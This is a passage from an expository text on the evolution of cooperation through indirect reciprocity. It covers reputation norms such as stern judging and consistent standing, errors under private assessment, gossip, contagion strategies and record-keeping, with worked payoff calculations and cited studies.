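Both rules require more information than image scoring does. To judge Carla's refusal, people must know whether Ben had a good name, which depended on whom he had refused, and so on. Sigmund doubts that people normally know this much about each other or can cope with so much information. If names are public, people need to remember only Ben's current name, not the chain of events behind it.

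In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all rules of this type. There are 16 ways to decide whom to help on the basis of the two people's names. There are 256 ways to judge the result on the basis of the names and the act. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight were evolutionarily stable and kept the level of help high in the donation game. These "leading eight" have the following rules in common:

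| Name of the person who can help | Name of the person in need | What to do | New name after helping | New name after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | help | good | bad |
| good | bad | refuse | varies | good |
| bad | good | help | good | bad |
| bad | bad | varies | varies | varies |

People with good names help each other, and anyone who refuses a good person gets a bad name. A good person may refuse a bad one without penalty, and a bad person can regain a good name by helping a good one. The eight differ in whether a good person may also help a bad one without penalty, which gives two possibilities, and in how people judge a bad person for helping or refusing another bad person, which gives four. A bad person helps another bad person if helping would restore their good name and refusing would not, and otherwise refuses.

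### When the public makes mistakes

Stern judging remains stable if errors are not too common. Suppose that the public wrongly judges someone with probability μ. If Ann helps someone good, she gets a good name with probability 1 − μ, and if she refuses, with probability μ. Helping therefore raises her chance of a good name by 1 − 2μ, and a good name is worth b. Helping is best if

(1 − 2μ)b > c.

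If she meets someone bad, helping lowers her chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ and also costs c, so refusing is always best. The inequality is therefore the only condition for stability. At μ = 0.05, b must exceed about 1.11c. With b = 3 and c = 1, stern judging is stable as long as fewer than a third of judgements are wrong.

Errors also reduce help much less than they do under image scoring. Everyone who follows the rule deserves a good name, including those who refuse to help someone with a bad name and those recovering from a bad name themselves. A share 1 − μ of people therefore have good names at any time, and at μ = 0.05 discriminators meet 95 per cent of requests.

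Other errors make the condition harder to meet. Sometimes Ann wants to help but cannot, or people mistake a refusal for help. If each of these happens 5 per cent of the time, in addition to the judging errors, b must be more than about 1.23c.

Glynatsi and colleagues find that simple standing, which differs from stern judging only in that nobody loses a good name by helping, has exactly the same condition. This is surprising, because stern judging has usually done better in evolutionary simulations. They suggest the reason is that people who break with stern judging lose more on average than those who break with simple standing, so selection against them is stronger.

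Among the leading eight, a rule called staying tolerates the widest range of errors. Under this rule, a bad person who meets another bad person stays bad whatever they do. A bad reputation therefore lasts longer, and avoiding one is worth more. At μ = 0.05, staying requires b to be more than about 1.06c, compared with 1.11c for stern judging.

A more lenient group of sixteen rules works only if b is more than 2c. Under these rules, people with bad names regain their good names even though they do not help good people. A good name is then worth only b − c, because someone with a bad name saves c by skipping one favour. That value must exceed c for helping to be worthwhile. With c = 1, these rules work if b = 3 but not if b = 1.5, whereas stern judging works in both cases.

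### Judging people by the rule you act on

Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked only at the donation game. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, widened the search to other two-person dilemmas in which both people act at the same time. They considered prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts. In a snowdrift game, two drivers face a blocked road. Each would prefer the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a deer only if they work together, and each would rather catch hares than wait for the deer alone. In all these games, the pair does best if both cooperate.

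Peña and colleagues also let the public judge people on all the information available in a single meeting, which is both people's reputations and both people's acts. This gives 65,536 ways of judging and, combined with 16 ways of acting, 1,048,576 systems. They calculated how often people cooperate under each system. They also drew 1,000 random games of each type and counted those in which nobody could do better by acting differently while the public kept judging in the same way. Errors occurred 2 per cent of the time, both in judging and in carrying out intended help.

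Exactly 1,024 systems were both highly cooperative and highly stable, with a clear gap between them and the rest. In all of them, people in good standing cooperate with good people and refuse bad ones, and the public thinks well of exactly those who act as the rule says they should. Peña and colleagues call this second property consistency. It fixes how to judge someone whose partner has also followed the rule. Eight judgements remain open, for cases in which the partner has broken it, so each way of acting has 256 consistent ways of judging. People in bad standing can help everyone, nobody, only good people or only bad people, which makes four ways of acting and 1,024 systems in total.

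Standing is not consistent, because a person in good standing is supposed to refuse Ben, but can help him without losing her good name. Only two of the leading eight are consistent. One is stern judging, and the other is consistent standing, under which Carla loses her good name if she helps Ben while in good standing. If judging errors are very rare and people always carry out what they intend, all eight rules are stable in every prisoner's dilemma. In the other games they perform very differently:

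| Rule | A good person who helps a bad one gets | When two bad people meet, a good name goes to those who | Stable in snowdrift games | Stable in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (L1) | a good name | help | all | none |
| Consistent standing (L2) | a bad name | help | all | all |
| Simple standing (L3) | a good name | help or refuse | none | none |
| L4 | a good name | refuse | two thirds | none |
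| L5 | a bad name | help or refuse | none | all |
| Stern judging (L6) | a bad name | refuse | two thirds | all |
| Staying (L7) | a good name | do neither | none | none |
| Judging (L8) | a bad name | do neither | none | all |

The failures in stag hunts come from excessive tolerance. Suppose two people who hunt deer together get 4 each and two who both catch hares get 2 each. If one catches hares while the other waits for the deer, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. Carla, in good standing, meets Ben, who is in bad standing and goes after the deer to make amends. She gets 3 if she refuses to join him, as the rule requires, and 4 if she joins. Under standing, she keeps her good name either way, so people who cooperate with everyone do better than those who follow the rule. Under consistent standing, she loses her good name if she joins Ben, so at the next meeting her partner refuses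 to join her and she gets 0 instead of 4. Over the two meetings she gets 4, compared with 7 if she had refused Ben.

In snowdrift games, the important case is a meeting between two people who both have bad names. Suppose that two drivers who both dig get 5 each, someone who digs alone gets 3 while the other gets 6, and both get 0 if nobody digs. Under stern judging, two bad drivers refuse to dig, get 0, and regain their good names. At the next meeting each gets 5, for a total of 5. A driver who digs anyway to make amends gets 3, but the public disapproves because she has helped someone bad. At the next meeting she digs again while her partner refuses, and she gets another 3, for a total of 6, so people like her can invade.

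Under consistent standing, two people with bad names help each other and both regain their good names. Each gets 5 at this meeting and 5 at the next, a total of 10. Someone who sits in the car instead gets 6, keeps the bad name, and then has to dig alone for 3, a total of 9. Making amends is always the better choice, because two people who both cooperate get more in total than a pair in which only one does.

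When errors are this rare, some systems produce nearly full cooperation and almost only good reputations. Peña and colleagues prove that such a system is stable in every game they consider only if it is consistent and people in bad standing help everyone. There are 256 systems that meet these conditions. Consistent standing is the simplest, and the only one among the leading eight.

All eight rules are stable in the donation game, so this does not settle which is best for people who only exchange favours. It matters for groups whose members also have tasks that one of them would do alone if necessary, or projects that need everyone. Such groups could in principle use a different rule for each type of game, for example standing for snowdrift games and L5 for stag hunts. But everyone would have to recognise which game two people were playing and judge them by the rule for that game.

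Some consistent systems have no apology. In one, people in bad standing refuse to cooperate with anyone, and the public respects them for it. Peña and colleagues compare this with honour cultures, in which people lose respect if they let an insult pass, although people in their model cannot retaliate against the specific person who wronged them. Systems without apology are stable in all snowdrift games and stag hunts, but only in two thirds of prisoner's dilemmas. In the donation game they are stable only if b is more than 2c, like the lenient rules that Glynatsi and colleagues describe.

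### How discriminators first spread

Discriminators, like tit-for-tat players, can do badly when they are rare, because a good name brings help only from other discriminators. If a share x of the population are discriminators and the rest always refuse, a good name is worth xb instead of b.

Under image scoring or stern judging, discriminators and refusers behave differently only when someone with a good name needs help. The discriminator then pays c and gets a good name, worth xb, and the refuser gets a bad one. Discriminators therefore out-earn refusers only if x is more than c/b, which is one third in the example. Nowak and Sigmund's formula for a limited number of rounds gives a higher threshold,

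x > (c/b) × (2 − w)/w,

or 41 per cent if there are ten rounds on average, and 50 per cent if there are five.

Tit-for-tat players need to make up only about 6 per cent of the population at w = 0.9, because a refuser can exploit each of them just once. Under stern judging, refusers keep regaining good reputations by refusing one another. If a tenth of the population are discriminators, nearly half of the refusers have good reputations at any time, and the discriminators waste help on them.

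The leading eight differ greatly in this respect. Under standing, consistent standing, staying and judging, a bad person who refuses another bad person stays bad, so a refuser who has once turned away a good person never recovers. Without errors, discriminators soon help only each other and, given enough rounds, can spread from any starting share. Errors give some refusers good reputations, so discriminators again need a minimum share to spread. With b = 3, c = 1 and errors in 5 per cent of judgements, that minimum is about 12 per cent under staying and 37 per cent under stern judging.

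Chance can carry a small group over a threshold of this kind, which is how discriminators returned in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. In the runs with cycles, help was worth ten times its cost and each individual took part about six times per generation, so the formula gives a threshold of about 14 per cent. If help had been worth only three times its cost, the threshold would have been 47 per cent, which is far harder to reach by chance. The simulation that started with a random mix of cut-offs avoided the problem because about half of the individuals were already willing to help newcomers.

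These calculations also apply when people imitate whoever is doing well, because imitation changes the shares in the same way as inheritance. Even with a starting share of a fifth, reputation may not win against other ways of keeping track, since token users took over in most of the simulations by Ferraciolli and colleagues.

Discriminators can also decline by chance, as tit-for-tat players can. Under image scoring without errors, they behave exactly like unconditional helpers once the refusers have gone, so their share drifts until it falls below the threshold and refusers return. In a version with a fixed number of rounds, Nowak and Sigmund found that refusers could succeed only if they appeared rarely. When a few appear soon after the share of discriminators has dropped slightly below the threshold, they do well at first, but mostly by exploiting unconditional helpers. The share of discriminators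 then rises above the threshold again, and the refusers die out. If no refusers appear for a long time, the share of discriminators can drift so low that the next few refusers take over.

In the models where discriminators compete with refusers, everyone already agrees on how to judge people, even the refusers, who never help. Individuals can change how they act, but one person who judges differently has no effect on anyone's public reputation. The models therefore explain how people come to act on reputations given a shared way of judging, but not why a population of refusers, who have no use for good reputations, would keep track of them.

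## When people disagree about who is good

So far, everyone has shared the same opinion of each person, even when that opinion was mistaken. In most groups, people have different information. Under private assessment, each observer holds their own opinion of everyone else. Two observers can disagree because only one saw what happened, because one misread it, or because they already disagreed about someone involved.

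### How one disagreement becomes many

Suppose Ann and Dan both see Ben refuse to help Carla. Ann thinks Carla is good and Dan thinks she is bad. Both follow stern judging, so they approve of people who help the good and refuse the bad. Ann concludes that Ben is bad, and Dan concludes that he is good. They would also have disagreed if Ben had helped Carla, because Ann would have approved and Dan would not. If they then see Emma help Ben, they will disagree about her too, although neither has made a new mistake.

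A single mistaken judgement can start this kind of disagreement. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) gives an example with three people. Ben helps Ann, but Carla wrongly decides that he is bad. Given that opinion, she is supposed to refuse to help him at the next opportunity, and she does. Ann and Ben both think Ben is good, so they now think badly of Carla.

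Under stern judging, two observers agree about a person exactly when they agreed about whoever that person last helped or refused, unless one of them makes a mistake. Let μ be the chance that an observer misjudges someone, and let m = 2μ(1 − μ) be the chance that exactly one of the two does. If they agree about a share a of people, then after everyone has been judged once more they agree about

a(1 − m) + (1 − a)m.

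This equals a only when a is one half, which is how often two people would agree if each judged by tossing a coin. At μ = 0.05, observers who start in full agreement agree on about 90 per cent of people after one round of judgements and 56 per cent after ten. At μ = 0.01, agreement takes fifty rounds to fall to about 57 per cent.

Random opinions remove the reason to help. An observer approves of a discriminator only if she shares his opinion of the person he met. She now does so half of the time, so half of all requests fail. She approves of a constant refuser equally often, because she thinks badly of half of the people he refuses. With b = 3 and c = 1, a discriminator who has one chance to help and makes one request gets 1 on average, while a refuser gets 1.5. Satoshi Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki had already found these random opinions in *Effect of assessment error and private information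 on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013). With public reputations and the same 5 per cent error rate, 95 per cent of requests succeed under stern judging.

### The leading eight without a shared opinion

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight, the rules that keep giving stable when reputations are public. In their simulations, 50 people meet in random pairs, and help gives the recipient five times what the giver gives up. Each onlooker sees each act with probability 0.9 and mistakes help for refusal, or the reverse, 5 per cent of the time. People can follow one of the eight rules, always help or always refuse. From time to time someone copies another person, usually one who is doing better, and very rarely someone tries a strategy at random. The table gives the share of time the population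 spent on each strategy.

| Rule available | Followed the rule | Always refused | Always helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (L1) | 30% | 66% | 4% |
| Consistent standing (L2) | 89% | 11% | under 1% |
| Simple standing (L3) | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |
| L4 | under 1% | almost 100% | under 1% |
| L5 | under 1% | almost 100% | under 1% |
| Stern judging (L6) | under 1% | 100% | under 1% |
| Staying (L7) | 24% | 70% | 6% |
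| Judging (L8) | 50% | 50% | under 1% |

Under L3 to L6, refusers regain good reputations by refusing one another, so followers of these rules can hardly spread once refusers have taken over. Under standing and staying, the population cycled through discriminators, unconditional helpers and refusers, as in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. The 50 per cent figure for judging is misleading because followers of that rule came to think badly of everyone and never helped.

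Only consistent standing competed successfully, and even then the average level of help rarely exceeded 65 per cent when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the chance of being seen. Their further simulations suggest that people who depart from it in a single judgement may also be able to invade.

They also worked out what happens when one person wrongly thinks another is bad, everybody otherwise thinks well of everybody, and no further mistakes occur. Under simple standing, the misjudged person regains a good name by helping anybody, which takes about 50 interactions in a group of 50. Under stern judging, recovery takes about 175 interactions on average, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the group never recovers and ends with one person and the other 49 thinking badly of each other. Consistent standing always recovers, but more slowly than simple standing. In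 the simulations, onlookers made about two new mistakes at every interaction, so under a rule that repaired mistakes slowly, many were uncorrected at any time.

### Which rules survive, and for what benefits

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculated the outcome for large groups in which everyone sees every act. In the paper with the three-person example, they compared all 16 ways of judging that use only the act and the observer's opinion of the person in need. Only three can be evolutionarily stable. The first is to think badly of everyone, the second approves only of helping good people and produces almost no help, and the third is simple standing.

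Simple standing works because observers approve of anyone they see help, whatever they think of the recipient. Ann and Dan may disagree about Carla, but if Ben helps her, they both approve of him. When observers make errors at a low rate μ, people refuse about 2μ of requests. Half of these refusals occur because a share μ of observers misjudge any given person who has just helped. The other half occur because a share μ of people have just refused someone whom they alone thought bad, and almost everyone disapproves of them. With 1 per cent errors, about 98 per cent of requests succeed.

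At μ = 0.1, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that simple standing is stable when b is between 1.92c and 4.38c, and the range widens as errors become rarer. Their companion paper, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), appears to contradict this. It reports that with very rare errors simple standing is stable only if b is less than 2c, which would rule out the running example of b = 3 and c = 1.

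The two papers' results differ because their invaders differ. In the companion paper, the invaders help everyone, whatever they think of them. They do 2μ more favours than discriminators, but avoid the bad reputation that comes from mistaken refusals, so others refuse them only μ of the time instead of 2μ. They gain μb and lose 2μc, and therefore do better if b is more than 2c. In the first paper, the generous invaders judge everyone to be good, but slip at the usual rate and then refuse. They lose their good reputation as often as discriminators do, so they gain much less. With 1 per cent errors, they can invade only if b is above about 26c. Simple standing therefore survives at b = 3 only if nobody helps entirely without judging.

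The companion paper divides the leading eight into three groups. Standing, L4 and staying behave like simple standing, because observers approve when a good person helps a bad one. All four rules produce nearly full help and share the limit of 2c.

Under consistent standing and L5, observers disapprove when a good person helps someone they think is bad, so disagreements spread. The disagreements stop spreading when someone the observers think is bad helps another person, because the helper regains a good name whatever anyone thinks of the recipient. The rate of helping settles at around 80 per cent when errors are rare. But these rules are stable over a wider range of benefits, because observers sometimes think badly of unconditional helpers for helping people they think are bad.

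Stern judging and judging have no such stopping point, and people who follow them meet at most half of requests. Refusers can always invade stern judging, and they can invade judging unless b is at least five to ten times c.

These results conflict with the simulations less than they seem to, for two reasons. Hilbe and colleagues set b at 5c, a value at which unconditional helpers can invade all four rules in the first group. Also, a rule is evolutionarily stable if it can resist rare newcomers, but to do well in the simulations it must be able to return after refusers have won.

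### Bringing opinions together

Gossip is the most obvious way to reduce disagreement. In a 2024 model, Kawakatsu and colleagues compared two kinds of gossip: swapping opinions with random peers and consulting a single source. They found the two equivalent once the amounts of gossip are suitably adjusted, and calculated the minimum amount needed for giving to remain stable.

A simplified model of stern judging shows how much opinion-sharing is needed. Suppose that after each round of judgements, a neighbour picked at random for that round tells everyone else their opinion of each person. Listeners adopt each opinion with probability g and otherwise keep their own. Everyone, including the neighbour, makes judging errors 5 per cent of the time.

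| Chance g of adopting the neighbour's opinion | Share of people two observers agree about | Requests met | Helping good people pays if b is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | never pays |
| 25% | 63% | 62% | 2.8c |
| 50% | 82% | 79% | 1.4c |
| 75% | 94% | 89% | 1.2c |
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 1.1c |

With b = 3 and c = 1, people need to listen to the neighbour only about a quarter of the time. The neighbour need not be more accurate than anyone else, because a mistake everyone shares does not lead to further disagreements.

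Gossip can be false, however, and people who refuse to help have a motive to lie. When people make errors in passing on opinions, a group needs more gossip. Kawakatsu and colleagues also found that biased gossip can help or hurt, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

A shared institution, such as a committee that publishes its verdicts, takes the neighbour's place. If everyone accepts the verdicts, assessment is public again, as in the last row of the table. A committee can also be more accurate than one person. If three witnesses each err 5 per cent of the time and the majority decides, fewer than 1 per cent of verdicts are wrong, and about 99 per cent of requests succeed. Someone has to do this work, though, and members have to accept the verdicts. If each member accepts only half of them and otherwise trusts their own judgement, about one request in ten fails.

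Observers can also judge an act from the actor's viewpoint. If Ann knows that Ben thinks Carla is bad, she can approve of his refusal to help Carla even though she thinks Carla is good. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin found in 2019 that this makes unjustified refusals rarer. In the running example with 5 per cent errors, discriminators meet 84 per cent of requests instead of 50 if observers following stern judging take the actor's viewpoint half the time.

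Refusers can excuse themselves by claiming to think badly of others. A refuser who holds the usual opinions of others gets help with only 19 per cent of his requests, because observers know that he refused people he thought were good. If he convinces them that he thinks badly of everyone, he gets help with 57 per cent. His average payoff from one request and one chance to help is then 1.71, slightly more than the discriminators' 1.68. Taking other people's viewpoints therefore works only if observers can tell whether those people's opinions are sincere.

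### Looking more than once

The solutions described so far require observers to consult each other. In 2024, Michel-Mata and colleagues proposed that observers could instead look at several of a person's acts and tolerate some bad ones, which they summarise as "look twice, forgive once". They found that this can produce agreement without gossip or institutions.

Suppose observers judge only the act, as in image scoring, and think badly of someone only if two acts both look like refusals. Let p be the chance that an act looks like a refusal. People then refuse a share p² of requests, so with 5 per cent errors

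p = 0.05 + 0.9p².

The solution is p = 0.052, and people refuse fewer than 3 requests in 1,000. If they looked at only one act, they would refuse half of all requests. Constant refusers still get help less than 10 per cent of the time.

Tolerance allows occasional shirking. With b = 3 and c = 1, someone who refuses 15 per cent of requests at random is refused help only 3 per cent of the time and gets an average payoff of 2.05, compared with 1.99 for everyone else. A test against only people who always help or always refuse would not detect this kind of cheating.

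Graded scores work in a similar way. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) model people who score each other, instead of judging each other simply good or bad, and help those whose score is high enough. They found that such scores correct errors. Suppose Ann scores Ben from 0 to 5, adding one when he seems to help and subtracting one when he seems to refuse, and helps him if his score is 3 or above. If he always helps and she misreads 5 per cent of his acts, his score will be below 3 only about once in 7,000 cases. If she instead judged him good or bad by his latest act, she would wrongly think him bad once in 20.

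The same score also makes her slow to notice a change. If Ben has a 5, she will still help him after he refuses twice in a row, but not after a third refusal. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* uses a different model, in which reputations and help both vary continuously. It finds that giving needs a higher ratio of b to c if opinions respond weakly to what people do, or if help responds weakly to opinions.

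A graded score resembles a favour balance, since both rise when someone helps. But Ben's balance falls when he receives help, while his score falls when he refuses to give it. If he is ill for a year, needs a lot of help and has no chance to give any, his balance drops far below zero but his score doesn't change. Balances across a group always add up to zero, whereas everyone can have the top score at once. A balance also leaves less room for opinion because it only counts favours. Under private assessment, Ann and Dan may give Ben different scores.

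### Own experience or hearsay

People can avoid disagreements about third parties by relying only on how others have treated them. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) models both this approach and judging people by how they treat anyone. In the model, onlookers misread acts with probability ε, but people never misread what others do to them. Under both approaches, people judge only the latest act and sometimes forgive a refusal.

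The thresholds for the chance of meeting again are those that Pal and colleagues later used. Hearsay has the lower one exactly when

(1 − 2ε)b > c.

This is the same inequality as for stern judging with public names. If onlookers misread more acts than it allows, giving can last only between people who meet often enough to rely on their own experience. Mixing hearsay with experience does not help, because whenever some mixture can support full giving, one of the two can do so alone. If people misread acts towards themselves just as often as acts towards others, hearsay is always at least as good as experience.

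The hearsay strategy in this model, which Schmid and colleagues call generous scoring, is the counterpart of generous tit-for-tat. In a group of 50 with one observation in 20 mistaken and an even chance of meeting again, its followers forgive 62 per cent of refusals, compared with a third under generous tit-for-tat. With this much forgiveness, players do equally well by helping or refusing, as under image scoring with forgiveness. No other strategy can therefore do better, however complex, but others can still become common by chance. Observers do not need to agree about recipients, because they judge donors only by whether they helped.

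The two kinds of judgement also differ in how easily they spread. In simulations with 50 people and b = 5c, populations could use one kind or the other:

| Chance of meeting again | Time spent near conditional giving, own experience | Time spent near conditional giving, hearsay |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 15% | 64% |
| Certain | 94% | 75% |

When people meet only a few times, hearsay works better than personal experience because news about a refuser reaches people before he can exploit them. When meetings continue indefinitely, this no longer matters because a refuser's gain from first meetings becomes negligible. Hearsay then does worse, because people who refuse a refuser look bad to onlookers. Among many refusers, a few discriminators who rely on hearsay therefore get bad reputations and stop helping each other, while those who go by their own experience continue to do so.

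When people could choose between hearsay and their own experience, they mostly used hearsay if it was reliable and they met a moderate number of times, and their own experience if hearsay was unreliable and they met often. When they met rarely and made many errors, they did not help at all. Frequent experiments with new strategies reduced giving much more when people relied on hearsay than when they relied on their own experience, because discriminators who use hearsay do well only when they are common.

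### Missing information and punishment

People also often know nothing about someone. Kim and Murase (2025) separate two versions of this problem, both with public reputations, in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*.

If the public misses some acts, and a person's reputation stays the same until the public sees their next one, giving is as stable as it would be if every act were seen. When the public sees only half of all acts, Ann's help is half as likely to affect her reputation, but the reputation she earns lasts twice as long on average, so the two effects cancel exactly. They would not cancel exactly under private assessment, where different people miss different acts and so disagree.

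In the second version, from Nakamura and Masuda's *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (2011), people sometimes cannot find out the reputation of the person in need. Full giving then requires them to help strangers as well as good people. If others know a person's reputation with probability q, the result is again Nowak and Sigmund's condition that q must exceed c/b.

Kim and Murase then add costly punishment, in which someone gives up α to reduce another person's payoff by β. Suppose that people punish those they know to be bad, and that anyone who only refuses to help a bad person gets a bad reputation. When others know your reputation, you gain b if it is good and lose β if it is bad, so the difference is now b + β. If others know it with probability q, helping is worthwhile when q(b + β) is more than c, what the helper gives up, and punishing is worthwhile when it is more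 than α. If a helper gives up 1 to provide 3, and a punisher gives up 1 to take away 3, people need to know each other's reputations only a sixth of the time, instead of a third without punishment.

The threat of punishment does almost no harm when errors are very rare, because hardly anyone has a bad name. It does a lot of harm when many people have bad names by mistake. An earlier study that Kim and Murase discuss found that when reputations are inaccurate, people punish so often that the group frequently does worse than if nobody ever helped. Punishment is therefore most useful where people often have no information about each other, but the information they do have is seldom wrong.

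## Strangers, networks and newcomers

Reputation works only if people know something about whoever asks for their help. In a large market or an unfamiliar city, Ann may know nothing about the person who asks, and may not recognise him if they meet again. Economists model people in such settings as self-interested players in one repeated game, and ask whether Ann could still have a reason to help.

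### Contagion

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation although its members know only their own experience. Pei (2023) describes the strategy in *Lecture 16*. In each round, everyone meets one random partner, and both decide at the same time whether to help. Nobody can identify a partner or see what other pairs do. People help until they or a partner refuses, and from then on they refuse everyone.

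If Ann refuses Ben, he refuses his next partner, who refuses the one after that, and eventually someone refuses Ann. Economists call this contagion. It gives Ann a reason to help Ben even if she will never meet him again.

Ann has to be more patient in a larger group. With b = 3 and c = 1, she does better by helping in a group of two if δ is at least 0.33. The minimum rises to 0.54 in a group of four, about 0.80 in a group of 50 and about 0.89 in a group of 1,000. If she refuses, the number of refusers roughly doubles each round at first, but in a group of 50 she still does better for four rounds than if she had kept helping, because most of her partners have not yet been refused. For any δ below 1, contagion does not deter her if the group is large enough.

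Ben must also be willing to pass the refusal on to Carla, his next partner. He has no quarrel with her, and helping her would slow the collapse. Refusing her saves him 1, but in a group of 50 it also brings the collapse forward by about 0.4 rounds, which loses a perfectly patient person about 1.2. Ben therefore refuses her only if his δ is below about 0.95. Above that level, he would rather protect what is left of the group's cooperation, so Ann has less punishment to fear. Kandori proved that victims will carry out the punishment if they would lose enough by helping someone who refuses, but Pei points out that this loss has to be implausibly high in large groups.

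Mistakes are the other weakness. If each person accidentally refuses to help once in 1,000 meetings, a group of 50 can expect its first accident after 20 rounds. About eight rounds later, everyone refuses to help everyone else, and helping never resumes.

Glenn Ellison addressed both problems in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) by making the punishment milder. Suppose a public lottery after each round sometimes results in an amnesty, after which everyone helps again. In a group of 50 with δ = 0.95, an amnesty chance of about 15 per cent per round works. Ann then weighs the threat as if she faced permanent punishment with a δ of 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, which is just enough to deter her. Ben has less reason to protect the group by helping Carla, because an amnesty may soon end the collapse anyway. Ellison showed that a suitable chance of amnesty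 always exists if people are patient enough, and that nearly everyone keeps helping if accidents are rare enough.

People can also do without the lottery by splitting the rounds into four separate games, each played every fourth round. A refusal in round 1 then leads to refusals in rounds 5, 9 and 13 but not in the rounds between. With δ = 0.95, a round four steps away has a weight of about 0.81, which gives the same balance of incentives as the lottery. Accidents still end all giving eventually, but each one damages only a quarter of the rounds.

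An amnesty does not help against people who never help anyone. After meeting many refusers, Ann may conclude that such people are common and so have no reason to start helping again. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, find that contagion fails if even a small fraction of the population has fixed behaviour of this kind, which they consider likely in any large group.

### Records of a person's own acts

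Kandori's paper also shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates it systematically. Standing and stern judging use such labels. A simpler record would list only what Carla did, not to whom.

Like image scoring, such a record cannot give people a strict reason to help the good and refuse the bad in the donation game. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that it can in some other games. The table gives Carla's payoffs in three of them, scaled so that mutual help is worth 1 to each person.

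| Game | Both help | Carla refuses a partner who helps | Carla helps a partner who refuses | Both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving off a predator, which is dangerous to do alone | 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Donation game with b = 3, c = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A chore that one person can nearly finish alone | 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

Let g be what Carla gains by refusing a partner who helps, and l what she gains by refusing a partner who refuses. In all three games g is 0.5, but l is 2.5 with the predator, 0.5 in the donation game and 0.25 with the chore. Her loss from a mark on her record has to be greater than g, or she would refuse everybody, and less than l, or she would help everybody, including refusers. With the predator, any loss between 0.5 and 2.5 works. With the chore, no loss does. The donation game is exactly on the boundary, because g and l both equal c/(b − c) there.

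Economists call acts complements when g is less than l, so that a player gives up less by helping if the partner helps too, and substitutes when g is greater than l. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) prove in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that if g is at least l, the only equilibrium in which everyone strictly prefers to follow the rule has everyone always refusing.

### Tolerant triggers

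When acts are complements, the 2020 paper proposes a simple rule, the tolerant trigger strategy. A person's record is the number of times they have refused to help, including times when others mistook their help for refusal. Two people help each other if both have fewer than K refusals on record, and otherwise both refuse. Refusals are never erased, but old members leave and newcomers start with clean records.

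K, the number of recorded refusals that gives a member a bad name, must be high enough to allow for mistakes, but if it is too high, newcomers can refuse to help for a long time before they get a bad name. Small changes in K can have large effects. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) gives an example in which people stay for five rounds on average and 2 per cent of helpful acts are recorded as refusals. If one recorded refusal is enough for a bad name, only 25 per cent of members have good names in the long run. If it takes two, the share is 98.5 per cent in a group that starts with clean records, but 65 per cent in one where everybody starts with a bad name.

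There are also limits on how many people can have good names. Suppose members stay for a long time, mistakes are rare, and a share s of members have good names. A newcomer gets 1 from each partner with a good name, so she earns s per meeting. The average member earns only s², because both partners need good names. Newcomers lose the difference, s(1 − s) per meeting, by collecting marks. They get one whenever they refuse a partner with a bad name, which happens in a share 1 − s of meetings. Each mark therefore reduces a newcomer's total earnings by about s, which must be greater than g.

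The other limit comes from people who are one mark away from a bad name. If Carla is in this position and meets Ben, who has a bad name, refusing him ends her good name for good. If she helps him, she pays l but keeps it until she meets another bad partner. Before that happens, she can expect s/(1 − s) meetings with good partners, each worth 1. If 80 per cent of people are good, that is four meetings, and she would rather pay 2.5 to help Ben. She refuses him, as the rule requires, only if l is greater than s/(1 − s), or

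s < l/(1 + l).

With the predator, between 50 and 71 per cent of people can have good names, so at best people help each other in about half of all meetings. If g is greater than l/(1 + l), tolerant triggers cannot sustain any help.

More elaborate rules can do better by using the order of a person's acts as well as their number. The 2021 paper shows that such rules can bring help close to 100 per cent if g is less than l and either g is below 1 or l is greater than g + g². When refusing a helper is very tempting, with g at 1.5 for example, l must exceed 3.75. In that case, some people must help even those who refuse them. These people are close to a permanently bad name and will accept the loss l to avoid another mark. Helping refusers slows the growth of their own records, so fewer people end up as permanent refusers.

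### Adding a little context

Clark and colleagues also show that a record of what both partners did supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game. Carla keeps her good name if she and Ben refuse each other, because the record shows that neither helped, and she loses it if she refuses someone who helped her. Nobody has to look up Ben's history. But the method relies on both people acting before they can respond to each other. When Carla drives Ben to the airport, he does nothing at that meeting that would show whether he deserved the ride.

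Heller and Mohlin reach a similar result for people who see only a few of a partner's past meetings, chosen at random. If they see what both people did in those meetings, cooperation is stable when refusing a helper gains less than half of what it costs the helper. In the donation game, this means b must be greater than 2c. They also find that cooperation can survive in every prisoner's dilemma if observers see only how someone treated partners who helped, because refusing a refuser then can't harm anyone's reputation.

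### Records that people can edit

Online sellers sometimes persuade customers to delete bad reviews, or arrange for good ones. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, finds that people who can do either will almost never help if they expect to stay in the group long enough.

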